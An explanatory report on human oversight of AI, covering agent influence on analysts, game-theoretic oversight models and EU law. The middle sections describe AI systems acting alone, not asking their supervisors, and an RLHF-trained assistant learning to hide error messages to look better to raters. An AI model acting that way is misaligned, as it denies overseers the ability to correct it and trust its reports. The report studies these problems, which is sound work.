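If the agent caused even half of that improvement, Greenfields should probably want its analysts to use it. A serious coding error can also push an estimate across the board's threshold, and nobody would defend the result. It may be worth losing some independence on questions with two reasonable answers to get far fewer wrong answers.

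However, the comparison is much weaker evidence than the 86%. All 50 participants in the trial had an agent, and the coin flips determined only which side it took. The people who worked without one may have differed in skill, motivation or working conditions.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals took a company's data-science hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to give invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted finishing less so that they could break the task down and examine the agent's work. Because everyone had the agent, the study does not show how they would have done without it.

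### How developers oversee software agents

Software developers have more experience of this kind of oversight than people in most professions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them. All used agents for work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and most had been programming for seven years or more.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They set limits on what it could do and worked out a plan with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the result. Reviewing was difficult, so they looked for shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

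Tests check only the cases somebody thought to include. If an agent misunderstands a task and then writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Tests help even less with judgement calls, such as whether to weight farms equally or by production, because code that does either could pass every test.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, because people at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these habits exist among heavy users, but not of how common they are.

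Usage records cover far more people. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. These figures count sessions in which the user had stopped answering requests, so they don't measure how often users approve the requests they see.

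Even that approval rate would be hard to interpret on its own, like the radiologists' rates of agreement with their AI. If 1 request in 100 were dangerous, an overseer who never made a mistake would approve 99% of all requests, and someone who clicked "yes" without reading would approve 100%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users were still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to make corrections they could once have made by refusing the agent's request for approval. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that users often had information the agent needed but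 lacked.

The agent also stopped by itself, 35% of the time to offer the user a choice between approaches. This gives people a real chance to make the judgement calls, but the Greenfields trial suggests that how the agent presents the options could largely determine the outcome.

An agent that takes a side also makes it difficult to measure who is in charge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to analyse about 400,000 sessions. The classifier credited people with about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan. A user who says "yes, compare the changes instead" may get credit for a decision that the agent had just argued for. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that scientists who leave choices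 of method to an agent hand over part of the judgement that makes their results valid.

### Ways to keep the choice with a person

Analysts are often advised to write down their own view before asking the agent. This is useful mainly because it leaves a record, so a colleague can see that the analyst changed sides and ask why. It may also make analysts a little harder to sway, but participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and judging first did not protect the physicians in the heart-sound trial.

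Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest having agents give the best argument for each option. This addresses the cause more directly, because they attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". But an agent could still influence the choice through the order or wording of the arguments, and a busy analyst may just ask which option it recommends. The trial did not test this remedy, but the same coin-flip design could. If presenting both sides works, the 72-point gap should shrink towards zero.

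Users can also give the agent more precise instructions, which leave it less room to choose. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent studied whether an exposure affected the risk of a disease. Its conclusions depended on whether the framing matched prior beliefs, with a gap of 88 percentage points between the two framings. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the variables measured after the exposure. More than half of the gap still remained, and the user had to know in advance which choices mattered.

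The most promising approach may be to report several analyses instead of choosing one. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses of the Greenfields data, and an agent could run them all. The analyst could then tell the board that, for example, 11 of the 16 estimates exceed the threshold and that most of the others weight farms by production. The analyst should commit to reporting all 16 before seeing any results, because an agent that can quickly run many analyses also makes it easy to pick the most convenient one.

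An auditor can also rerun the agent with the same data and instructions to find out which options it usually favours. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an agent's choices can be replayed, unlike a human researcher's. The rerun would not capture changes the analyst asked for after seeing the results.

Some of these choices should not belong to the analyst or the agent. The cooperative's goals partly determine whether to value crop per hectare or crop per dollar, and whether a large farm should count for more than a small one. Greenfields' board could settle both questions before anyone opens the data.

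## A formal model of an AI that knows more than its supervisor

An AI agent that has read a company's entire codebase, or a robot that has scanned a loaded shelf, may know about a danger that its supervisor cannot see. The supervisor may be able to prevent the harm only if the machine gives her the chance. Game theory, the mathematics of how parties choose what to do given their goals and knowledge, can show when a machine whose goal is to help would give her that chance.

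### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what she wants. The robot is considering one action. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 units to its supervisor and a 30% chance that it is worth -10 units.

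| Robot's choice | If the action is good for her (70%) | If it is bad for her (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −10 | +4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | +10 | 0 | +7 |

Waiting for the supervisor's decision is the robot's best choice because she stops only the actions that are bad for her. The robot's goal is to satisfy her preferences, so it has an incentive to leave its off switch working. That incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain about her preferences.

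The robot's incentive to wait for its supervisor's decision also weakens if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly in 10% of cases, waiting is worth 6 units instead of 7, and if she chooses wrongly in more than 30%, the robot does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. Making the robot extremely unsure of itself is not a good solution, because it would be much less useful.

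The person in this game knows what the action is worth to her. That assumption is reasonable if the only question is whether she wants coffee, but she can't judge a plan to lift a box if she doesn't know that the shelf is broken.

### Play, ask, trust and oversee

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the AI proposes an action and chooses either to "play", which means acting without consulting anyone, or to "ask". At the same time, the person chooses how to respond if the AI asks. She can "trust", which lets the proposal go ahead, or "oversee", which lets her change or stop it.

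| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | Proposal goes ahead | Proposal goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | Proposal goes ahead | Person can change or stop it |

The supervisor can intervene only if the AI asks, and the AI decides when to ask. Under the deferral rules for breast screening, by contrast, designers decide in advance which cases the machine hands over.

Overman and Bayati prove that if the AI and the person have identical goals, the AI never benefits from acting alone in a way that leaves her worse off. This is true almost by definition, but they also show that any harm to her is limited if the goals differ only slightly.

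In a simulation of tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the AI learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. However, the "human" was another language model that learned alongside the AI, so the result is weak evidence of how real supervisors would behave.

### The warehouse robot that does not ask

In the Oversight Game, neither the person nor the AI has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a version in which both do. Only the person knows what she values, and only the AI knows whether its proposed action is safe.

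Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. The robot's cameras and force sensors have detected that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The supervisor manages the floor but has no background in robotics and cannot read the sensor data.

| Outcome | Value to the supervisor | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if the bracket is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
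| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0% | 70% |
| Robot drops the item | −700 | 0% | 20% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 15% | 0% |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 80% | 0% |

Multiplying each value by its chance gives an average of +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is broken. The supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so for her the expected value of going ahead is:

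0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49

Stopping the robot is worth 0, so she would let it go ahead.

The robot knows that the bracket is broken. But asking the supervisor interrupts the work, which lowers the result by 100 units. If she approves the pick anyway, the average result falls from −840 to −940. The robot therefore does not ask, and the stack probably falls. Both wanted to avoid the fall, and the robot had the information to prevent it.

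The supervisor's threshold is the chance of a hazard, *q*, at which going ahead is worth the same as stopping:

(1 − q) × 430 = q × 840, so q = 430 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 0.34

She would oversee the robot if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. Her estimate of 30% is just below that.

Tong describes the same situation in software, where a chief executive supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite part of the login system and discovers that the change will expose a hidden bug, which the executive cannot detect.

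### Treating a question as a warning

The supervisor mistakenly ignores what she could infer from a question. Suppose she and the robot both understand that it asks only when it has found a hazard. A question then raises her estimate of the probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and she stops the pick. The only loss is the 100 units from asking the question.

The table uses Tong's payoffs to compare this arrangement with others.

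| Arrangement | Shelf is sound (70%) | Bracket is broken (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never asks | +430 | −840 | +49 |
| Robot asks only about hazards, but she approves anyway | +430 | −940 | +19 |
| Robot asks every time, and she approves | +330 | −940 | −51 |
| Robot asks only about hazards, and she stops the pick | +430 | −100 | +271 |

A robot that asks every time is worse than one that never asks, because its questions cost time and tell her nothing.

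The robot doesn't know what the supervisor values, so its decision is harder than it looks in the table. In the example, it thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the values above and a 50% chance that she would want the pick to go ahead even with a broken bracket. When it has found a hazard, asking gains an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 units. Hazards occur 30% of the time, so the average gain over all picks is 96 units.

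Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how common hazards are, because the robot asks only when it has found a hazard.

Tong's robot is never wrong about the shelf, but real sensors give false alarms. By Bayes' rule, a question raises the supervisor's estimate that the bracket is broken from 30% to her 34% threshold if the robot is about 1.2 times as likely to ask when the bracket is broken as when the shelf is sound. If she starts at 1%, the robot must be about 51 times as likely to ask. A robot that asked about every broken bracket and 2% of sound shelves would be only 50 times as likely to ask, so she would approve the pick, and given her values she would be right to. When hazards are rare, even a low rate of unnecessary questions means the supervisor should stop treating the robot's questions as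 warnings.

The robot might do better to report that the bracket is broken, but in Tong's model it can only ask or stay silent. Similarly, the robotaxi in Austin sent a question without explaining what it would do with the answer. A specific report could persuade a supervisor who would ignore a question alone, if she trusts the robot's sensors.

### How repeated rounds can repair the failure

If the same hazard lasts for many picks, the supervisor can learn about it from what goes wrong. With a broken bracket, 90% of picks end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and neither ever happens with a sound shelf. She would usually discover the problem after one pick, but the average loss from that pick is 840 units.

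She learns more slowly if safe and hazardous picks often look the same. Tong shows that the average number of picks she needs to see is roughly:

picks needed ≈ distance to her threshold ÷ information per pick

The distance is the gap between her starting estimate and her threshold, measured in log odds. The information per pick is the average amount that one outcome moves her estimate along that scale. Suppose another supervisor starts with an estimate of 1%, also has a threshold of 34%, and sees incidents in 20% of hazardous picks and 10% of safe ones. By Tong's formula, she would start to oversee the robot after seeing, on average, between 88 and 104 hazardous picks.

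The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to approve. It loses 100 units and the harm still occurs, but if she later realises that it asks only about hazards, she will stop the next pick. If a payoff in the next round counts 90% as much as one now, asking is better than never asking when the chance that she would want to stop is above about 13%. Tong does not work out whether asking is better than letting her learn from accidents, or what combination of the two would be best.

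Both repairs are easier in the model than in a real warehouse, because the model's hazard never changes. A real supervisor would face a different shelf each time, so she would need to learn how reliable the robot's questions are in general. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) studied a related problem in which a machine learns how to advise a person who has private information. They prove that in the worst case the machine can do little better than try each way of giving advice in turn.

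### Two untested assumptions

Tong's exact results cover a single decision, and nobody has tested the model with people. The solution requires a supervisor to draw the right conclusion just from the fact that the robot asked. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had trouble combining their own judgement with an explicit probability, so a busy warehouse supervisor may not draw that conclusion without training.

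The model also assumes that the robot and the supervisor have the same goal. A robot whose only goal was to complete picks would have no reason to warn her. The warehouse failure is therefore best seen as a problem that remains even if engineers give an AI the right goals.

### When a better-informed person gets fewer questions

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving a supervisor more information can make an AI consult her less. In this version of the off-switch game, the supervisor and the AI share a goal, but each may see only part of the situation. Both reason perfectly, and the AI can consult the supervisor without penalty.

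In one example, a person wants an AI to delete some files by running a piece of code. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which type of code it has. Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the supervisor can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the AI to ask every time, and for her to allow the code on version 2 and stop it on version 1. This plan has an average payoff of 1.

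Now suppose she can see the whole version number. If the AI still asked every time, the best average would be about 1.17. They can do better if the AI runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. When it asks, she knows the code is type B, so she stops it on version 1.0, where it would crash her computer, and allows it otherwise. The average rises to about 1.33, but the AI now asks only half as often.

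The AI uses the question to tell her something, as Tong's robot does when it asks only about hazards. But it sometimes runs type A on version 1.1, which she would have stopped if she had known. As with Waymo's requests for help, the number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well oversight works, because an AI that asks less may be using its questions better or may be avoiding its supervisor.

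Garber and colleagues also prove two simpler results. The AI can always leave the decision to the person without making the outcome worse if she knows everything relevant that the AI knows, or if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. But if the AI can tell her only somewhat more than before, it may ask her less often.

More information can even lower the average payoff if the person ignores what they could infer from being asked, as Tong's supervisor does. Garber and colleagues do not know how often situations like these arise in practice. They also warn that a payoff may leave out some of what a person cares about, so an AI that asks less because doing so raises the payoff could still do harm.

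One response is to give the AI a separate reason to accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a small set of goals that guarantees the AI will accept correction in an adapted version of the game.

### Training on ratings from people who see only part of the work

These models start with an AI that already shares the person's goals. In practice, developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if those people see only part of what the system did.

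The raters have to guess at the rest, so their ratings measure how good the work looks to them. Training then favours whatever looks best, even if something else would be better.

In one example, an AI assistant installs two software packages, and a person rates its work by reading a log. The assistant can run the second installation normally or with a command that hides error messages. If it hides them and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after the first package.

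Suppose installing both packages is worth 11 units and installing only the first is worth 1. A failed second installation brings the total to −4 if the log shows the error, and −5 if the assistant hid it. The second installation works half the time. When the second package doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so she values the result at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4.

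| Assistant's behaviour | If the installation works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors: true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Shows errors: value to the rater | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors: true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Hides errors: value to the rater | 11 | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Training teaches the assistant to hide errors because doing so looks better to the rater, even though it is worse. With these numbers, training would favour showing errors only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure.

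More suspicious raters can cause a different problem. If the second installation is very likely to fail, the assistant should stop after the first. But a rater who assumes a hidden failure whenever the log shows nothing about the second installation will rate that choice poorly, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation anyway and display the failure. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked last week and leaves no time to plan the next week. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if training on a partial view produces worse behaviour than the best available, the system must be making its work look better than it is, sacrificing real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or both.

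The warehouse robot could learn bad habits in the same way. One in ten picks with a broken bracket looks normal at first, but the shelf later becomes unstable. If the supervisor rated each pick as soon as it finished, training would not penalise that damage.

Developers can try to correct for what raters cannot see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of estimating what a rater thinks the AI did and applying the rating to that instead of to what it actually did. Lang and colleagues tested a similar correction with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The correction produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors, because the ratings were not enough to determine how much the rater would mind them. Showing raters the error messages would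 remove that uncertainty, though for long and complex tasks they may not have time to read everything the system did.

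## What European law requires of human overseers

In Lang and colleagues' example, raters rewarded an assistant for hiding errors because they saw only part of its work. Organisations that use AI decide what their overseers can see and what they are allowed to change. The EU's AI Act will set a legal minimum for both. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits, as well as much of the software that reads medical scans.

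### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Allegheny County, which deliberately told its hotline staff little about the risk score, would have trouble meeting the first requirement if it were in Europe. Detecting failures is also difficult. In the heart-sound trial, few physicians mentioned unprompted that their AI had got worse.

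Overseers must "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a much weaker requirement than having to resist it. A hospital could warn its doctors about the bias in training and argue that it had complied, even if they accepted wrong suggestions as often as before. Sterz and colleagues find the clause out of place because automation bias is only one of many psychological problems that affect overseers. The list omits under-reliance, although the overseer in the thousand-patient example did harm mainly by overriding correct answers.

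Overseers must interpret the system's output correctly, using any interpretation tools available. The apparent double counting in the chest X-ray experiment suggests that this can be hard even when the output is a simple probability. Sterz and colleagues note that the list omits the system's inputs, which can matter as much as its outputs.

Overseers must be free to ignore, override or reverse any output, or not to use the system at all. American bail judges already had this freedom, and most used it badly.

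Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A robot arm may be safe as soon as it stops, but software that controls a patient's ventilator needs a safe way to hand over control.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The two people can rely on the same evidence, so they could easily make the same mistake, as could two remote agents watching the same unclear video.

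### Who has to do what

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The deployer's duties in this table come from the May 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
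| Build in oversight measures where technically feasible | Follow the provider's instructions and carry out its oversight measures |
| Identify other measures that the deployer should take | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Supply the system in a way that lets overseers do the five things above | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it appears to present a risk |

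This division makes sense because a software company cannot know how busy a hospital's doctors are, and a hospital cannot redesign the software. But the company may not know who will supervise the system, and the hospital may not know how the system fails. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch or how many correct outputs they reject.

Deployers are also free to organise their own staff. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per overseer. A company could appoint a well-trained person with full authority and give her 20 seconds to review each job application. A court might decide that she lacked the "necessary support", but the company would have to guess how much time was enough.

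### When the duties begin

The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are in the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Kind of system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
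| Systems already on the market by the relevant date, if their design does not change significantly | None, unless they are for public authorities |
| Existing systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the exemption for existing systems covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as at least one was lawfully on the market before the deadline. For example, a company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell the same tool to private employers in 2031 without meeting Article 14. The company might then hesitate to redesign the tool, even to make it easier to oversee.

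The amendment also softened a general duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that it is sufficient.

Lawmakers said the delay was partly because technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standard on human oversight was still a draft in September, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body.

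That standard may matter more to companies than the article itself. But the presumption can fail in court, where judges would have to decide whether the oversight was effective. Sterz and colleagues worry that the standards bodies, which must define effectiveness with little guidance from the Act, could produce a standard that courts later reject.

### When a score already counts as the decision

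Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view, and contest the decision.

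The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule easily. A lender could have an employee click "approve" under each automated recommendation and then argue that a person made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions.

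The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The court based its ruling partly on who has the information needed to explain a score. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but it would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain. The ruling places that duty on the agency.

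The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. As with the radiologists and their AI, a high rate of agreement does not prove that employees have stopped using their own judgment. But the test is how much the score determines what happens to the applicant, so a lender cannot avoid it just by showing that someone read the file.

The EDPS recommends a similar approach, though not as a legal interpretation. If people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their employer should presume that the process is automated and safeguard it accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

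According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act say that human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. A company can therefore use a human reviewer to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but not to avoid Article 14 of the AI Act.

### Officials who did not know why a family was flagged

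From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefits its officials should check. Amnesty International described the system in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model gave each application a score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand, but they were not told why a score was high. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an application's score.

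The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and often demanded that they repay all their benefits because of a small mistake. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause. Officials also investigated all the customers of particular childcare agencies, and a harsh interpretation of the law allowed them to reclaim the full amount.

An official who knew that an applicant's nationality had raised the score could have given the score less weight. Without the reason, officials knew only that something might be wrong somewhere in the file, and people who search a file for mistakes often find one.

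This can make a useless model look accurate. Suppose 20% of applications contain a small mistake, and the model's scores are unrelated to whether an application contains one. Officials check the 1,000 highest-scoring applications and find 200 mistakes. The model appears to have caught 200 careless or dishonest families, but 1,000 applications chosen at random would have contained about as many mistakes. Officials would discover this only if they also checked some low-scoring applications, which is again the selective labels problem.

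A tool like this would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 14 would then require that overseers be able to override it, understand its limitations and interpret its output correctly. The officials could override the tool by rejecting a flag, but they could hardly have understood its limitations or interpreted a score correctly when nobody told them the reasons for it. However, the article does not expressly require that overseers see the reasons for each output, and it mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account. The tax authority could therefore have argued that no tool existed to explain its model. A court might well have rejected that argument, but the article would be stronger if it ruled the argument out.

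The delay matters here too. If a public authority were using such a model today, it would have until August 2030 to comply.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

The table sets the Act against the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, largely following their own comparison.

| Condition | What it requires | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
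| Causal power | The overseer can change the system's behaviour or its effects | The right to override and stop the system, and overseers with the necessary authority |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and how to avert it | Understanding of the system and its outputs, and overseers with competence and training |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The option to override or stop, and awareness of automation bias |
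| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Almost nothing directly |

The Act does most to secure overseers' causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions. The Polish employment advisors whose managers forbade overrides had a pseudo-option. The Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support should help people in their position, if regulators check office practice as well as the manual.

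European law only partly ensures that overseers are informed. The provider has to explain the system, but nobody has to supply facts about a case that both the system and the overseer lack. Even facts that the system does have may not reach the overseer, as in the Dutch case.

The Act's provision for self-control is weaker still. The right to press a stop button is of little use to an overseer who is no longer paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that nobody could stay focused on it, and conclude that such oversight would be ineffective however good the controls are. A regulator could treat a tolerable workload as part of "necessary support", but the Act does not spell this out.

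The law can do least about overseers' intentions, because it regulates actions rather than motives. Its fines give companies a reason to comply, but an overseer may have other priorities. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, a manager must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to add people who look weaker on paper.

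Making overseers accountable can also backfire. Someone who has to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand to avoid the paperwork, or because the reason is hard to put into words. A company that wants honest decisions could ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including some where the overseer agreed with the system.

### Does a human overseer make bad systems easier to adopt?

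A more basic objection is that laws like Article 14 may do harm even when organisations follow them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticised such policies around the world, drawing on 41 documents according to Sterz and colleagues. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
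2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore do little to prevent harm.
4. Agencies and vendors can still point to the human overseer to justify using a flawed algorithm, and to avoid blame when it does damage.
5. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using.

Hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many scores that were wrongly low, so the claim that people cannot oversee AI decisions effectively is too strong as a general rule. But given the results for bail judges and radiologists, a government takes a large risk if it assumes, without testing them, that its overseers will succeed.

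Whether requiring human oversight reduces wrongful decisions depends on what an agency would have done without the requirement. Suppose an algorithm used alone would make 100 wrongful decisions a year, overseers would reduce that to 70, and the old process without an algorithm makes 50. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, requiring oversight prevents 30 wrongful decisions. If it would have kept the old process, but adopts the algorithm because a human overseer makes it look acceptable, the requirement adds 20. With these numbers, the requirement reduces wrongful decisions on average only if there was more than a 40% chance, or 20 ÷ (20 + 30), that the agency would have used the algorithm unsupervised.

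We rarely know that chance, so this part of the argument is more a plausible warning than an established finding. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

Many people hope that human overseers will notice unfairness, even if they are not good at improving accuracy. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had an AI programmed to be fair, while others had a generic one that discriminated.

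Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, but their own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

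This supports the claim that human overseers are a poor safeguard against discrimination, although people may behave differently when their decisions affect real applicants and their own jobs. It also fits the finding that the law does little to ensure that overseers have the right intentions.

Even a well-meaning overseer would struggle to detect discrimination, because it often shows up only across many cases. Suppose an AI recommends 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. An overseer who reviews ten of each would typically see it recommend six men and four women. But an AI that recommended both at a rate of 50% would produce a gap at least that large in men's favour about a quarter of the time. After 1,000 of each, a gap of 600 to 400 would be unmistakable.

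The person who reviews individual applications is therefore in the wrong position to find the problem. An employer that wants to prevent discrimination also needs someone "over the loop", who examines the totals and has the authority to change the system.

### Evidence before use

Green (2022) proposes that governments rely mainly on institutional oversight rather than on individual overseers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic body had reviewed and approved its case.

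Under this proposal, the Dutch tax authority would have had to explain why it needed a risk model and why nationality should affect the scores. It would also have had to test its officials, which would have cost little compared with the scandal. It could have given them correct and incorrect applications, with a mix of high and low scores in each group, and measured whether they wrongly rejected more of the correct ones when the score was high. It could have given a second group of officials the reasons for each score to see if that helped.

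The proposal has difficulties. People may be more careful in a test than after two years in the job, so the agency would have to keep measuring. For some decisions, such as bail, nobody can reliably determine the right answers in advance. And if approval takes years, the agency will meanwhile keep using its old process, which may be worse than the algorithm.

Institutions, like individual overseers, can lack power or information. The EDPS describes how England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was used. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm and was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements. A reviewing body would need access to the evidence and a real power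 to refuse.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe how people will oversee it. It does not require evidence that the oversight works, which would be much harder to produce, and no elected body has to approve the description.

### Other reasons to involve a person

Sterz and colleagues reply to critics that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, not uniformly bad, and that training and better design can help. They warn against abandoning oversight before people have agreed on what would make it effective. Their reply answers the strongest version of Green's claim about human ability, but not his demand for evidence. If oversight works in some settings and fails in others, an agency has even more reason to find out whether its own oversight works.

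Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides reducing errors. People who lose a benefit or are refused a loan may want to contest the decision before someone who can listen and change it. A reviewer who hears an appeal also has an advantage over one who checks files in advance, because the applicant can supply facts that neither the system nor the official had. A Dutch parent, for example, could have explained that a missing document was at the childcare centre.

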